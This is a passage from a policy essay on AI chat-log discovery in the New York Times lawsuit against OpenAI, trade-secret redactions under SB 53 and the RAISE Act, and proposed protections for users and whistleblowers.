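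OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its staff's logs from ChatExplorer, a tool that used OpenAI's models. The newspaper had claimed a reporter's privilege over those logs. But OpenAI had requested them, so both sides were trying to keep their own chats private while seeking access to the other's.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting use of the material protected users well enough. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. That distinction would be a poor basis for a general rule, since patients also speak voluntarily to their therapists. His decision is a limited endorsement of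 the order, because a district judge reviews this kind of order only for clear error or a mistake of law. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding neither.

In a separate case brought by music publishers, Anthropic had volunteered five million user conversations. So whether anyone argued for users' privacy depended on the provider's litigation strategy.

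Wang then called the volume of redactions in the logs OpenAI had prepared "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). Cautious redaction protects users but also hides evidence against OpenAI, and an outsider who sees only the redacted text can't tell which purpose a deletion served.

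In March she ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted text. They bring the total to 108 million, which is probably the source of Christakis's figure for the increase alone.

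### The fight over the sample

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that the company had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, redacted the sample until it was "unusable", and spent two years concealing that it could search its logs for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose and to tell the jury about the deletions. The public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind these claims, so outsiders can't judge them.

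O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the *Times* of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order for the 20 million logs, under access controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying irrelevant ones.

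In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. That is a fair criticism, although a company that collected less would also have had less evidence to offer the publishers or a bereaved family.

In October 2026 OpenAI used the sample in its own defence. Its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers' higher estimate isn't directly comparable, because it covered chats related to their articles even if ChatGPT hadn't copied anything word for word. The order that OpenAI resisted has made its expert's figure much more credible, because OpenAI isn't the only one able to search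 the logs.

Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that they were still waiting in early November. O'Brien and Noveck report that the *Times* has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. Few families could afford litigation like this over chat logs.

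### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A method of training a model can qualify. A user's account of her divorce is not OpenAI's trade secret, and neither is a fact that would merely embarrass the company. One incident file can hold all of these:

| Record | Whose secret is it? | Who should control disclosure? |
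|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | The user's | The user, or a judge |
| The chatbot's replies | Mostly the user's, because they reveal what the user wrote | The user, or a judge |
| Training methods and source code | The company's | The company, but a regulator may inspect them |
| Staff warnings about a known fault | Often nobody's | A regulator or court, after removing users' details and any real trade secrets |

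California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on new ones. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But SB 53 doesn't expressly give any agency the right to see it. California's public records law doesn't apply to the incident reports the state receives.

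New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach to redaction. The version the legislature passed in 2025 listed customer privacy and trade secrets as separate grounds. It also let the attorney general see a company's safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. That was better, because it let companies keep secrets from competitors without keeping them from the state.

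A recent dispute about redactions at Anthropic concerned the company's research, not its users. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied internal data on how fast that research was moving. METR's November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

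That may be a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. It is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. Readers can place some trust in the estimate because METR saw what they couldn't and was willing to criticise Anthropic, saying the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a regulator shouldn't have to depend on a company's consent.

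### Keeping the two kinds of secrecy apart

If only users could invoke the privilege, OpenAI couldn't use their privacy as its own defence. But users who are absent from a case can't invoke it. None of the people behind the 20 million chats appeared in court, and nobody but OpenAI was making these objections, however self-interested they were. A law could require providers to raise the privilege for absent users in lawsuits between other parties. When the provider is a party, the court could appoint an independent lawyer for the users at the provider's expense.

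*A bar on using reports against the user.* Medicine already protects addiction patients this way. Prosecutors will object that a user could escape punishment for a serious crime because his chat ended up in an incident report. The bar should therefore cover the report and anything the police learn from it, but not the original log, which they could still seek with a warrant if they had other grounds. Courts have experience with this distinction. Under *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), when the government compels a witness to testify in return for immunity, prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. That can be hard to prove, so some guilty users would probably still go free.

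A regulator with the power to see what a company has redacted can tell whether a deletion protects a user, a real trade secret or the company's reputation. Companies will reasonably worry about leaks. An agency that held the research secrets of every leading AI company would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and its staff might later work for a competitor. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the material on the company's premises without taking copies. The copyright case shows the drawback. OpenAI made the publishers inspect its training data on its own laptops in one room in San Francisco, and they complained of repeated cross-country trips and dozens of emails and calls. The regulator should therefore set the terms of access.

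*Protection for employees who report.* Regulators can't ask about problems they don't know exist, so they need employees to be able to report them. SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers about a breach of SB 53 or a serious danger involving a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who warned that ChatGPT was encouraging suicides would normally have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also covers only employees responsible for managing the most serious risks, so it probably wouldn't cover the contractors who read ChatGPT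 conversations.

Incident reporting in aviation covers a much wider range of jobs. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the FAA for different groups of workers, including flight attendants and technicians. A law for AI could similarly protect anyone who reports a serious harm to a regulator, whatever their job.

An employee may reveal users' conversations to expose the company. Giving a user's suicidal messages to a newspaper might do real good, but the user never agreed to it. The law could protect only confidential reports to a regulator or a lawyer, and require the employee to leave out names where possible. Federal law similarly gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Under such a law, an employee who found the regulator uninterested would have no protection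 for going to the press.
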